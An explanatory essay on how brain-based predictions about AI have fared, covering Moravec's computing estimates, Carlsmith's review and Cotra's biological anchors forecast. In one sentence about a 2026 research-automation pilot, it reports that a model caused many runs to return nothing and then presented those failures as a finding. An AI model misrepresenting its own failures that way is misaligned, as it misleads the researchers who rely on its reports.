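# How predictions about AI drawn from the brain have turned out

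## What a brain-based prediction about AI is and how to score one

A brain-based prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about future AI based mainly on a fact or theory about brains. Since the 1970s, researchers have used the brain to predict how much computing power human-level AI needs, which designs will work, which ways of learning can succeed, and when human-level systems will arrive. Some also use it to judge how hard it will be to get an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, which is called alignment.

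Hassabis (2017), in *Neuroscience Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, called the human brain "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". An engineer with a single working example will want to copy it. But a brain has an enormous number of features, and most of them may not matter, so it is hard to know which ones to copy.

### Brains and artificial networks

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. A neuron collects chemical signals from other neurons, and if they excite it enough, it sends a burst of electricity down a long fiber, which releases chemicals onto the next cells. The junction between two neurons is called a synapse, and the brain has roughly 100 trillion of them. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, and the procedure that determines these changes is called a learning rule. Perception, planning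 and language depend heavily on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain.

An artificial neural network is much simpler than a brain and is made of arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the idea to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as an on-off switch. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicized the perceptron, a machine that learned to predict whether the next hole in a punched card would appear on the left or the right. Each artificial neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, which represents the strength of a synapse, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network makes fewer errors. Modern networks mostly do this with backpropagation, which computes how each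 connection contributed to the error.

Artificial neurons only loosely resemble real ones. A maggot has a neuron that only signals how far its body has stretched, yet this neuron has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it conveys the amount of stretch by how fast it fires. Quanta Magazine reports that a modern network needs five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match the complexity of a single biological one. So the number of neurons in a network can't be compared directly with the number in a brain.

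People often confuse the computing speed needed to run a model with the total computing needed to train it. Engineers measure the speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and the total, called training compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs 2 FLOP per weight for every word fragment when it runs (one multiplication and one addition) and about 6 when it is trained, because the training program also has to work backwards through the network. A network with 100 billion weights therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce 50 fragments a second. Training it on 10 trillion fragments needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A computer just fast enough to run this model at that rate would take about 19,000 years to train it.

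One can at least try to estimate the compute needed to run a brain. Estimating the compute needed to train one requires first deciding whether training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only one lifetime of learning. Quanta raises this question about energy use, where researchers have not settled it, and it is just as hard to answer for compute.

### Four kinds of inference

Someone who argues from *quantity* bases a prediction about AI on a number taken from the brain. For example, they might argue that if the brain has 100 trillion connections and each carries about one signal a second, then the brain performs something like 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a computer that fast should be able to run a human-level mind. The estimate depends on the assumptions (ten signals a second would give 10¹⁵), and it doesn't show whether anybody will know what program to run.

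An argument from *design* borrows a plan of construction, which may be the overall architecture or the built-in structure (whatever a genome or a designer fixes before learning starts). Brains are full of loops in which signals return to cells they have already passed. In the mid-2010s many engineers thought speech and language systems should have such loops too, and built recurrent networks. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the design behind today's language models, does without them. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, emphasizes both how powerful transformers are and how little they resemble a brain.

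An argument from the *learning rule* concerns how experience should change a network. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that pathways in the brain strengthen with use and weaken without it. Rosenblatt applied this idea to machines, arguing that a computer could learn by adjusting its connections, without a programmer writing out each step. Critics have also argued that a method brains cannot use will have limited success, usually with backpropagation in mind.

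*Motivation* is about where goals come from. A baby feels hunger and pain before it has learned anything, and those inborn signals shape what it later wants. By analogy, an AI system's goals should depend on its reward function, which scores how well the system is doing, and training then increases that score. The analogy does not settle how closely the goals will match the reward function, since people also come to want things, such as chess titles, that no inborn signal rewards directly.

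Quantity claims are the easiest to check because they include numbers that can be clearly wrong. Motivation claims are the hardest because researchers have no agreed way to determine an AI system's goals.

### How much AI owes to neuroscience

If knowledge of the brain has already helped people build AI, that is some reason to trust forecasts based on it. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), by Anthony Zador and colleagues, says neuroscience "has long been an essential driver of progress" in AI. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* credits neuroscience with the idea that learning happens at synapses, convolutional networks for recognizing images, reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), and dropout, a training method that switches off random artificial neurons so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on a few of them. *Bridging Brains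 and Machines* (2025), a review of the same subject, calls the influence "undeniable".

The cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman disputed much of this in a 2024 review in the journal *Biological Cybernetics*. He argues that researchers cannot read a computational principle directly off a recording of neurons, because they must already have some idea of what structure to look for. Neuroscientists have mostly taken those ideas from other fields. Their models of efficient coding came from information theory, their models of memory from statistical mechanics, and their models of how a brain weighs evidence from statistical decision theory. On his account, AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and precise ideas moved mostly from AI to neuroscience.

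Gershman's most telling example comes from reinforcement learning. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published their first major paper on animal conditioning in 1981 and a chapter on the subject in 1990. Both relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used temporal-difference learning, in which a learner revises its estimate of future reward whenever the next moment turns out better or worse than it expected. Gershman reasons that if the animal data had been a powerful source of the idea, Sutton and Barto should have had it in 1981. The years in between involved slow work on the structure of the problem, and the exciting biological findings, including those on the brain chemical dopamine, came after that work. He makes a similar point about convolutional networks, which assume a uniformity that the original recordings from visual cortex contradicted.

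The 1981 comparison probably proves less than it seems to, because data can prompt a decade of work on a problem without containing the answer. Gershman also lists four standard examples of brain-inspired AI but examines only two, leaving out the oldest, the line of work from McCulloch and Pitts to Rosenblatt. That work is the best case for neuroscience's influence on AI. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey sympathetic to brain-inspired methods, lists what deep learning shares with biology: units that pass signals, all-or-none responses, many layers and adjustable connections. These features are very general, and the same survey calls the way standard networks propagate errors biologically implausible. Dropout looks weaker as an example. Neuroscientists have long known that neurons behave partly at random, but by Gershman's account their proposals about what the randomness is *for*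 have typically come from engineering.

Gershman recommends looking for convergence instead of inspiration. If engineers propose a method and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain, the method is probably on the right track. This is sensible advice for choosing among existing methods, but it is not much use to a forecaster, who needs evidence before engineers have proposed the method.

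Neuroscience's smaller role in recent years is less disputed. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) argues for more brain-like systems, but concedes that fewer new ideas have come from neuroscience as developers raced to use more computing power and data. The brain seems to have supplied some of AI's basic parts early on. It contributed less to the later, more specific methods, and that contribution is much harder to establish.

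### Scoring a prediction

People who argue about the brain's influence on AI start from systems that worked and look back for their origins. Predictions allow a fairer test, but only if the author recorded the prediction before the outcome and gave a reason for it.

Anyone can check a prediction that gives a number, a date, a range and a stated basis. Ajeya Cotra made one in January 2026, unrelated to brains, about how long a software task the best AI would manage by the end of the year. Her median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She based it on how fast that length had doubled in the past. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and where Cotra works. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve for the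 AI's chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative.

The 12-hour estimate was imprecise, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) also found that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

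Each prediction gets one of four verdicts. It *held up* if the outcome came about for the reason its author gave. It is *right result, wrong reason* if the outcome came about some other way. For example, suppose someone in 2015 had predicted that machines would write fluently within ten years because recurrent networks have loops like the brain's. Machines did come to write fluently in that time, but they used transformers, which lack those loops. A prediction *failed* if its date passed without the outcome or if events contradicted it. It is *unresolved* if its date lies ahead or the evidence is inconclusive, and a claim too vague to be wrong always stays unresolved.

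The distinction between the first two verdicts matters because a prediction that came true by luck is no evidence that facts about brains are a guide to AI. This distinction is also the hardest to draw, because it requires a judgment about why a system worked, and informed people can differ on that.

Even with these rules, the record is easy to misread because it preserves famous successes but not forgotten failures. The Transmitter calls reinforcement learning "another home run", but nobody can calculate a success rate from the successes alone, and histories of brain-inspired AI seldom dwell on ideas that engineers tried and dropped.

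Engineers also cite the brain after they have found a method that works, when they notice that something in the nervous system looks similar. Years later, readers can mistake the resemblance for the method's origin. Accounts of reinforcement learning, for example, now mention dopamine so often that it is easy to forget the algorithms came first.

Some claims fit any result. Hassabis wrote that if a newly found piece of biological computation proved critical to some mental function, it would be "an excellent candidate for incorporation into artificial systems". That may be good advice for a laboratory, but it predicts nothing, because a mechanism can be an excellent candidate whether or not copying it turns out to help.

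### What AI could do by December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but people disagree on whether the systems of December 2026 qualify, so a forecast of "AGI by 2030" can't be scored without its author's definition. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. AI could also handle software tasks that take a person a full working day. It did worse on open-ended work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models their research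 group's regular work, and the best model met 65% of the standards for a human employee, with every piece needing rejection or revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Fable 5.2 also fell short of the employee standard. The newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at Astra's launch that AGI was here, while the academic Ethan Mollick preferred "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, could fully automate AI research. People disagree partly over whether to judge a system by its best abilities or its worst,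 and partly over how well benchmarks reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

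## Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known prediction based on the amount of computing the brain does. He estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then plotted the falling cost of computing to predict when computers would reach that speed. Between the early 1970s and 1998 his estimate rose a hundredfold, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

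### The first estimate

Moravec's estimate came from his trouble with a program to steer a robot vehicle around obstacles with a camera. The program needed several minutes to process each picture. Moravec (1976) argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* that the laboratory's PDP-10 computer, which executed about a million instructions a second, was about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system.

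He got that number in two ways. First, he estimated that the eye handles about ten images a second and that the visual system applies about a thousand simple operations, such as finding edges, to each. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million-point picture, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match the visual system. Second, he compared switching rates. If 40 billion neurons can each turn on or off a thousand times a second, they produce 4 × 10¹³ bits a second, while the PDP-10 managed 8.5 × 10⁶ by the same measure. That ratio is about five million, so the estimate of one million is rough. A million PDP-10s would perform about 10¹² instructions a second.

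Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, saw no guarantee that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He also thought that existing computers might manage it if somebody programmed them well enough. His best objection was based on Moravec's own figures, which implied that a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything the visual system does to one picture. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if speed was all he lacked, he should already have been able to demonstrate human-level vision, but very slowly.

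McCarthy was right that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough memory. But nobody had the program, and a computer's speed also affects how quickly people can find it. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) explained that he often had to run his program for hours to tell whether a change had improved it. Many promising ideas were impractical to try because they would have made the program another 10 or 100 times slower.

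### From the retina to the whole brain

In the 1980s Moravec stopped counting switches and compared functions instead. The retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, was a good place to start because scientists knew roughly what it computes and robot vision programs did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in its final form. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

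10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second.

Engineers at the time would have called this 1,000 MIPS, or million instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by 10⁵ and got 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The multiplication by 10⁵ is the weak step. In 1988 Moravec scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But the 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10¹². The volume ratio is also doubtful, because Moravec described the retina as less than a centimeter square, whereas anatomists measure it at about 11 square centimeters. At that size the brain is only a few thousand times larger, and the total falls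 to a few trillion.

Hanson (1998) and others questioned the estimate in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thought the retina was a poor sample because it is flat and highly regular, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He estimated that the cortex has 10¹⁴ links between small groups of cells and that each link carries about 100 signals a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ operations a second. Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy, so it should maximize computation per unit of volume. He also rejected counting signals as a measure of computation, although he had made his own first estimate that way.

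Moravec used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been 10¹⁶ instructions a second, one part in 3,000 would have sounded just as plausible.

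Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions a second is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't apply to simulating the brain cell by cell. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which Moravec thought was probably too few to imitate a real one.

### What Moravec predicted

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, went back over his forecasts and the reasons he had changed them.

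| Period | Basis of the brain estimate | Operations per second | Computer | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, in a crash program | About 10 years |
| Late 1970s | Switching operations | 10¹² | A supercomputer | About 20 years |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

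These dates are for hardware, and people have since argued about whether Moravec was also predicting when machines would think. The argument is mostly about his 1988 book, which projected that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Some critics read this as a forecast of human-level AI by about 2010, which would make it clearly wrong. Defenders say he was predicting only computing power.

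Neither reading fits very well. Moravec's 2010 date was for a supercomputer, which he did not expect AI researchers to get, but he was also predicting more than hardware. According to the publisher's description of Moravec (1988), *Mind Children*, machines would reach human equivalence within forty years. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, likewise wrote that the earlier book had predicted "humanlike performance" from $10,000 computers in forty years. So it seems fair to hold him to a prediction of human-level machines by about 2028.

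By 1998 Moravec had moved the date back. The preface puts humanlike competence another forty years off, around 2038, and describes four generations of robots, a decade apart, with humanlike reasoning in the last. If the first arrived in 2010, as he hoped, the fourth would come around 2040. In a 1995 interview, included in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he said that by 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. The 1998 paper allows longer, half a century, for machines to match people at movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

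Moravec expected machine intelligence to follow hardware fairly closely because he thought weak computers had been holding AI back. By his account, AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because laboratories kept buying cheaper machines instead of faster ones. When their computing power began to double every year, programs started to read print, recognize speech and drive long distances. Robin Hanson, an economist, objected that Moravec had taken his examples from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers avoided because they required fast computers. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was their programs' lack of knowledge, which faster computers would not fix. Moravec conceded that other obstacles might appear in extreme cases, but still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

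Hanson's objection was a good one in 1998. It became much weaker once developers learned to train networks on enormous amounts of text, because they could then use computing power to get knowledge into a program.

### What happened to the hardware

Moravec's first price forecast was far too low. In 1978 he estimated that $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, and that a million of them would be enough for human equivalence. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would bring the cost of the million computers down to $1 million. But his 1998 paper gives the price of 1 MIPS in 1990 as $1,000, so a million MIPS would still have cost about $1 billion.

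The 1988 forecast did much better. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second, so the $10 million supercomputer arrived at least six years early. For the cheaper machine, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) lists Nvidia's V100 chip at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and about $10,000. The chip reaches that speed only on low-precision matrix multiplication, which is most of the computation in a neural network. In ordinary single-precision arithmetic it reaches about 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is still above the required 10¹³.

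The 1998 target of 10¹⁴ operations a second for $1,000 has more or less been met. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in 2025 at $999, exceeds that speed in low-precision arithmetic. A complete computer costs more than its graphics card, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth about as much as $2,000 in 2026. The larger problem is that Moravec meant general-purpose instructions. A graphics card is closer to Deep Blue's chess chips because it is very fast at one kind of work, although that turned out to be the kind AI needed.

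### Carlsmith's review

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He considered four methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

The *mechanistic* method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signaling and learning in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Moravec's retina calculation is an example of the *functional* method, which takes the computation needed to imitate a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales it up to the whole brain. The *limit* method relies on Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. The *communication*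 method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, is based on how much information the brain can move around.

Carlsmith relied mainly on the mechanistic method, which led him to consider 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls inside the plausible range, but Carlsmith gave less weight to functional estimates like Moravec's. It isn't clear how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does, or how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. Some newer network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers than Moravec's, and the finding that it takes five to eight layers of artificial neurons to match a single biological neuron may do so too.

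Carlsmith warned that the science was "very far from settled", that his experts were not a representative sample, and that the way he found them may have favored low estimates. He also estimated how much computing would be enough, and a more efficient program might need much less. The main problem for a forecaster, however, is the width of the range. From 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If computing power at a given price doubles every year, as Moravec assumed in 1998, the date when computers match the brain is uncertain by about 13 years. If it doubles every two years, the date is uncertain by about 27.

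### Running a language model and training one

The rule of 2 FLOP per weight for each token, or word fragment, counts only active weights, since many recent models use only some of their weights at a time. Developers of the strongest models of 2026 mostly keep the sizes secret, but DeepSeek published the details of its V3 model, released in December 2024. It has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. At 50 tokens a second, it needs

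2 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × 50 = 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second could therefore run about 27 copies of V3, and one with Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ could run about 270. It also needs far less memory than Moravec allowed for. He assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and V3's weights, at a byte each, take up less than 1% of that.

The figure for V3 suggests that 10¹⁴ operations a second is not absurdly low for a good deal of intellectual work. It doesn't show that V3 does the work of a brain with a twenty-seventh of the computation, because V3 reads and writes text, while a brain also has to see and to control a body. The choice of 50 tokens a second is also arbitrary, and is more than ten times as fast as people talk.

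The comparison also leaves out training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program once. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active weight per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second about 1,000 years. So cheap computers may be able to run a human-level program long before, or long after, somebody can afford to produce one. In her 2020 forecast, which drew on Carlsmith's work, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate directly how much computation training would take.

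In his 1998 paper, Moravec described large computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in a robot, which would do the learning once and copy the results into every machine. A thousand times 10¹⁴ is 10¹⁷ operations per second, and at that rate V3's training would take about a year, so his guess was surprisingly good. But in the same paper he doubted that anybody would use a $20 million supercomputer to develop a single artificial human when real ones were so plentiful. He seems not to have connected the two ideas. If what one expensive machine learns can be copied into millions of cheap ones, the expensive machine is worth buying long before every computer can match a brain.

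### Verdicts

From 1988 onward, computing kept getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, as Moravec said it would, and at about the pace his predictions required. The price forecast of the 1970s failed. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, refers to Moravec's "vindication", which is fair if it refers to his view that AI depended on computing power.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is *unresolved*. Reasonable ways of scaling up from the retina to the whole brain give figures from 10¹² to 10¹⁴, and Carlsmith's range extends a thousand times higher. A model that ran on less than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and clearly matched people at most intellectual tasks would show that Moravec's figure was enough for those tasks, but it wouldn't establish how much computing the brain does.

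The arrival date is also *unresolved*, since 2028 and his later dates are still ahead. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that Moravec considers AI broadly on track. He also admitted that he had wrongly expected advanced AI to consist of modules that people would program for particular functions, and that he hadn't foreseen how quickly neural networks would succeed. In 1998 he had told Sandberg that more specialized designs looked much better for robots. If human-level AI does arrive by 2028, the forecast should probably still count as having held up, because he based the date on cheap computing and not on any particular design.

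## The biological anchors forecast of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on the compute needed to train a human-level program, whereas Moravec had used the compute needed to run one. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much training compute "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would need. This was one part of working out when a developer could afford to train it. People usually call the report Bio Anchors because she took her compute estimates from brains, genomes and evolution.

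### How the model works

For each year, the model compares the compute required to train transformative AI with the compute a developer can afford. Cotra estimated how much compute training would require with 2020 methods, then lowered the estimate for later years to allow for algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The affordable amount depends on how much the developer will spend on one training run and how many FLOP a dollar buys. The forecast date is the year when the affordable amount overtakes the required amount.

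If everything grows at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

years to wait = log₁₀(compute required ÷ compute affordable today) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how much more efficient algorithms have become since a base year. Its yearly growth is therefore the growth in spending, times the growth in FLOP per dollar, times the growth in algorithmic efficiency.

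The compute required is the only part of the forecast that draws on biology. Nobody knew how much was needed, so Cotra used six estimates, the "anchors", and gave each a probability. The forecast therefore gives a probability for every year instead of a single date.

### The six anchors

The *lifetime* anchor treats growing up as the brain's training run. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range, for a billion seconds (about 32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get a median of 10²⁷ FLOP, mainly because artificial networks need much more experience than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes.

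Cotra then made an adjustment unrelated to brains. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million, and many companies could have paid for much more. If slightly more compute had been enough for transformative AI, she argued, somebody would probably have built it already. So she ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and gave less weight to amounts up to 10²⁷, which raised the median of the lifetime anchor to 10²⁸.

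Three *neural network* anchors start from the size of the brain instead of its life history. They assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP for every second of its experience, ten times the figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, which is in the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. The model then needs as much data as artificial networks of that size would be expected to need:

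training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples comes from experiments on how data needs grow with a network's size. The number of seconds per example, called the "effective horizon length", is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* describes it as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word, because the right answer arrives immediately, but it might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

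She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. Her short-horizon median corresponds to roughly 3 × 10¹³ examples:

10¹⁶ × 32 × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10³¹ FLOP.

The horizon is so uncertain because training mixes quick skills with slow ones. In one of Cotra's illustrations, some fraction of the data goes to the quickest skills, the same fraction of what remains to the next quickest, and so on up to skills that take decades. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is four fifths and 4.4 years if it is one fifth.

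The *genome* anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but assumes 7.5 × 10⁸ learned numbers instead of 3 × 10¹⁴, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes. The idea is that evolution searched for compact genomes that build large brains, and engineers might search in a similar way. Cotra doubted they could do it soon. Mice have about as much DNA as people, so by the same reasoning a network a tenth the size of a mouse's brain could have been trained to pick up new video games for about $2 million. People had tried to build such a network, but none existed.

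Finally, the *evolution* anchor counts all the computation in the nervous systems of our ancestors and the animals living alongside them. Cotra took the typical ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and assumed 10²¹ such animals alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a generally sympathetic retrospective, but that figure is 10,000 times too high. He also writes that every animal except nematodes was a rounding error, which isn't quite right. By Cotra's estimate, the people alive today together perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. She based the anchor's total on tiny animals because our ancestors were tiny for most of the period it covers.

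| Anchor | Stand-in for training | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 32 years of one brain's activity, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized model, as many learned numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
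| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even evolution's total computation would not be enough. Cotra chose the weights by judgment and said that other people might reasonably choose different ones.

### The forecast and what became of it

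The combined model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the report. Later that year, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

Her more recent forecasts rely much less on biology. In January 2026, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In an August post, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

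Her latest published view, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), is more dramatic. She started from METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was now probably the main reason. Because better algorithms are only one of the two factors in effective compute, she reasoned, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than two times, perhaps two to three. Researchers also need computers for experiments, so their own work must have sped up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she estimated that their work had sped up about ten times. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

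That is an extrapolation, not a median, and informed people disagree with it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) do expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. Progress in other fields may depend on data that a faster researcher can't simply produce. But very few people who accept the assumptions of Bio Anchors still defend a date in the 2050s.

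### The growth rates

Alexander traces the error to the growth rates, using a 2025 report card by John Crox and data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years from 2025, or grow by a factor of 1.41 a year. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, so that a dollar would buy 1.32 times as much each year. She expected algorithmic progress to add a further factor of about 1.3 a year.

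| Yearly growth | Bio Anchors | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 2.4x | 10.7x |

Alexander gives Cotra's expected growth in effective compute as 3.6x a year, but her factors multiply to about 2.4x. The 3.6x appears to be Epoch's figure for training compute, copied into the wrong place. The error makes her forecast look more accurate than it was.

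GPT-3 shows how much these rates matter. It had 175 billion weights, so by the usual rule its training took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The genome anchor, near the middle of Cotra's range, is 3 × 10³³, exactly ten factors of ten higher. At 2.4x a year, closing that gap from 2020 takes 10 ÷ 0.38, or about 26 years. At 10.7x a year it takes about 10. The mistaken 3.6x would give 18. (The 26 years is a little unfair to Cotra, who expected spending to rise faster until 2025, when one training run would cost $1 billion.)

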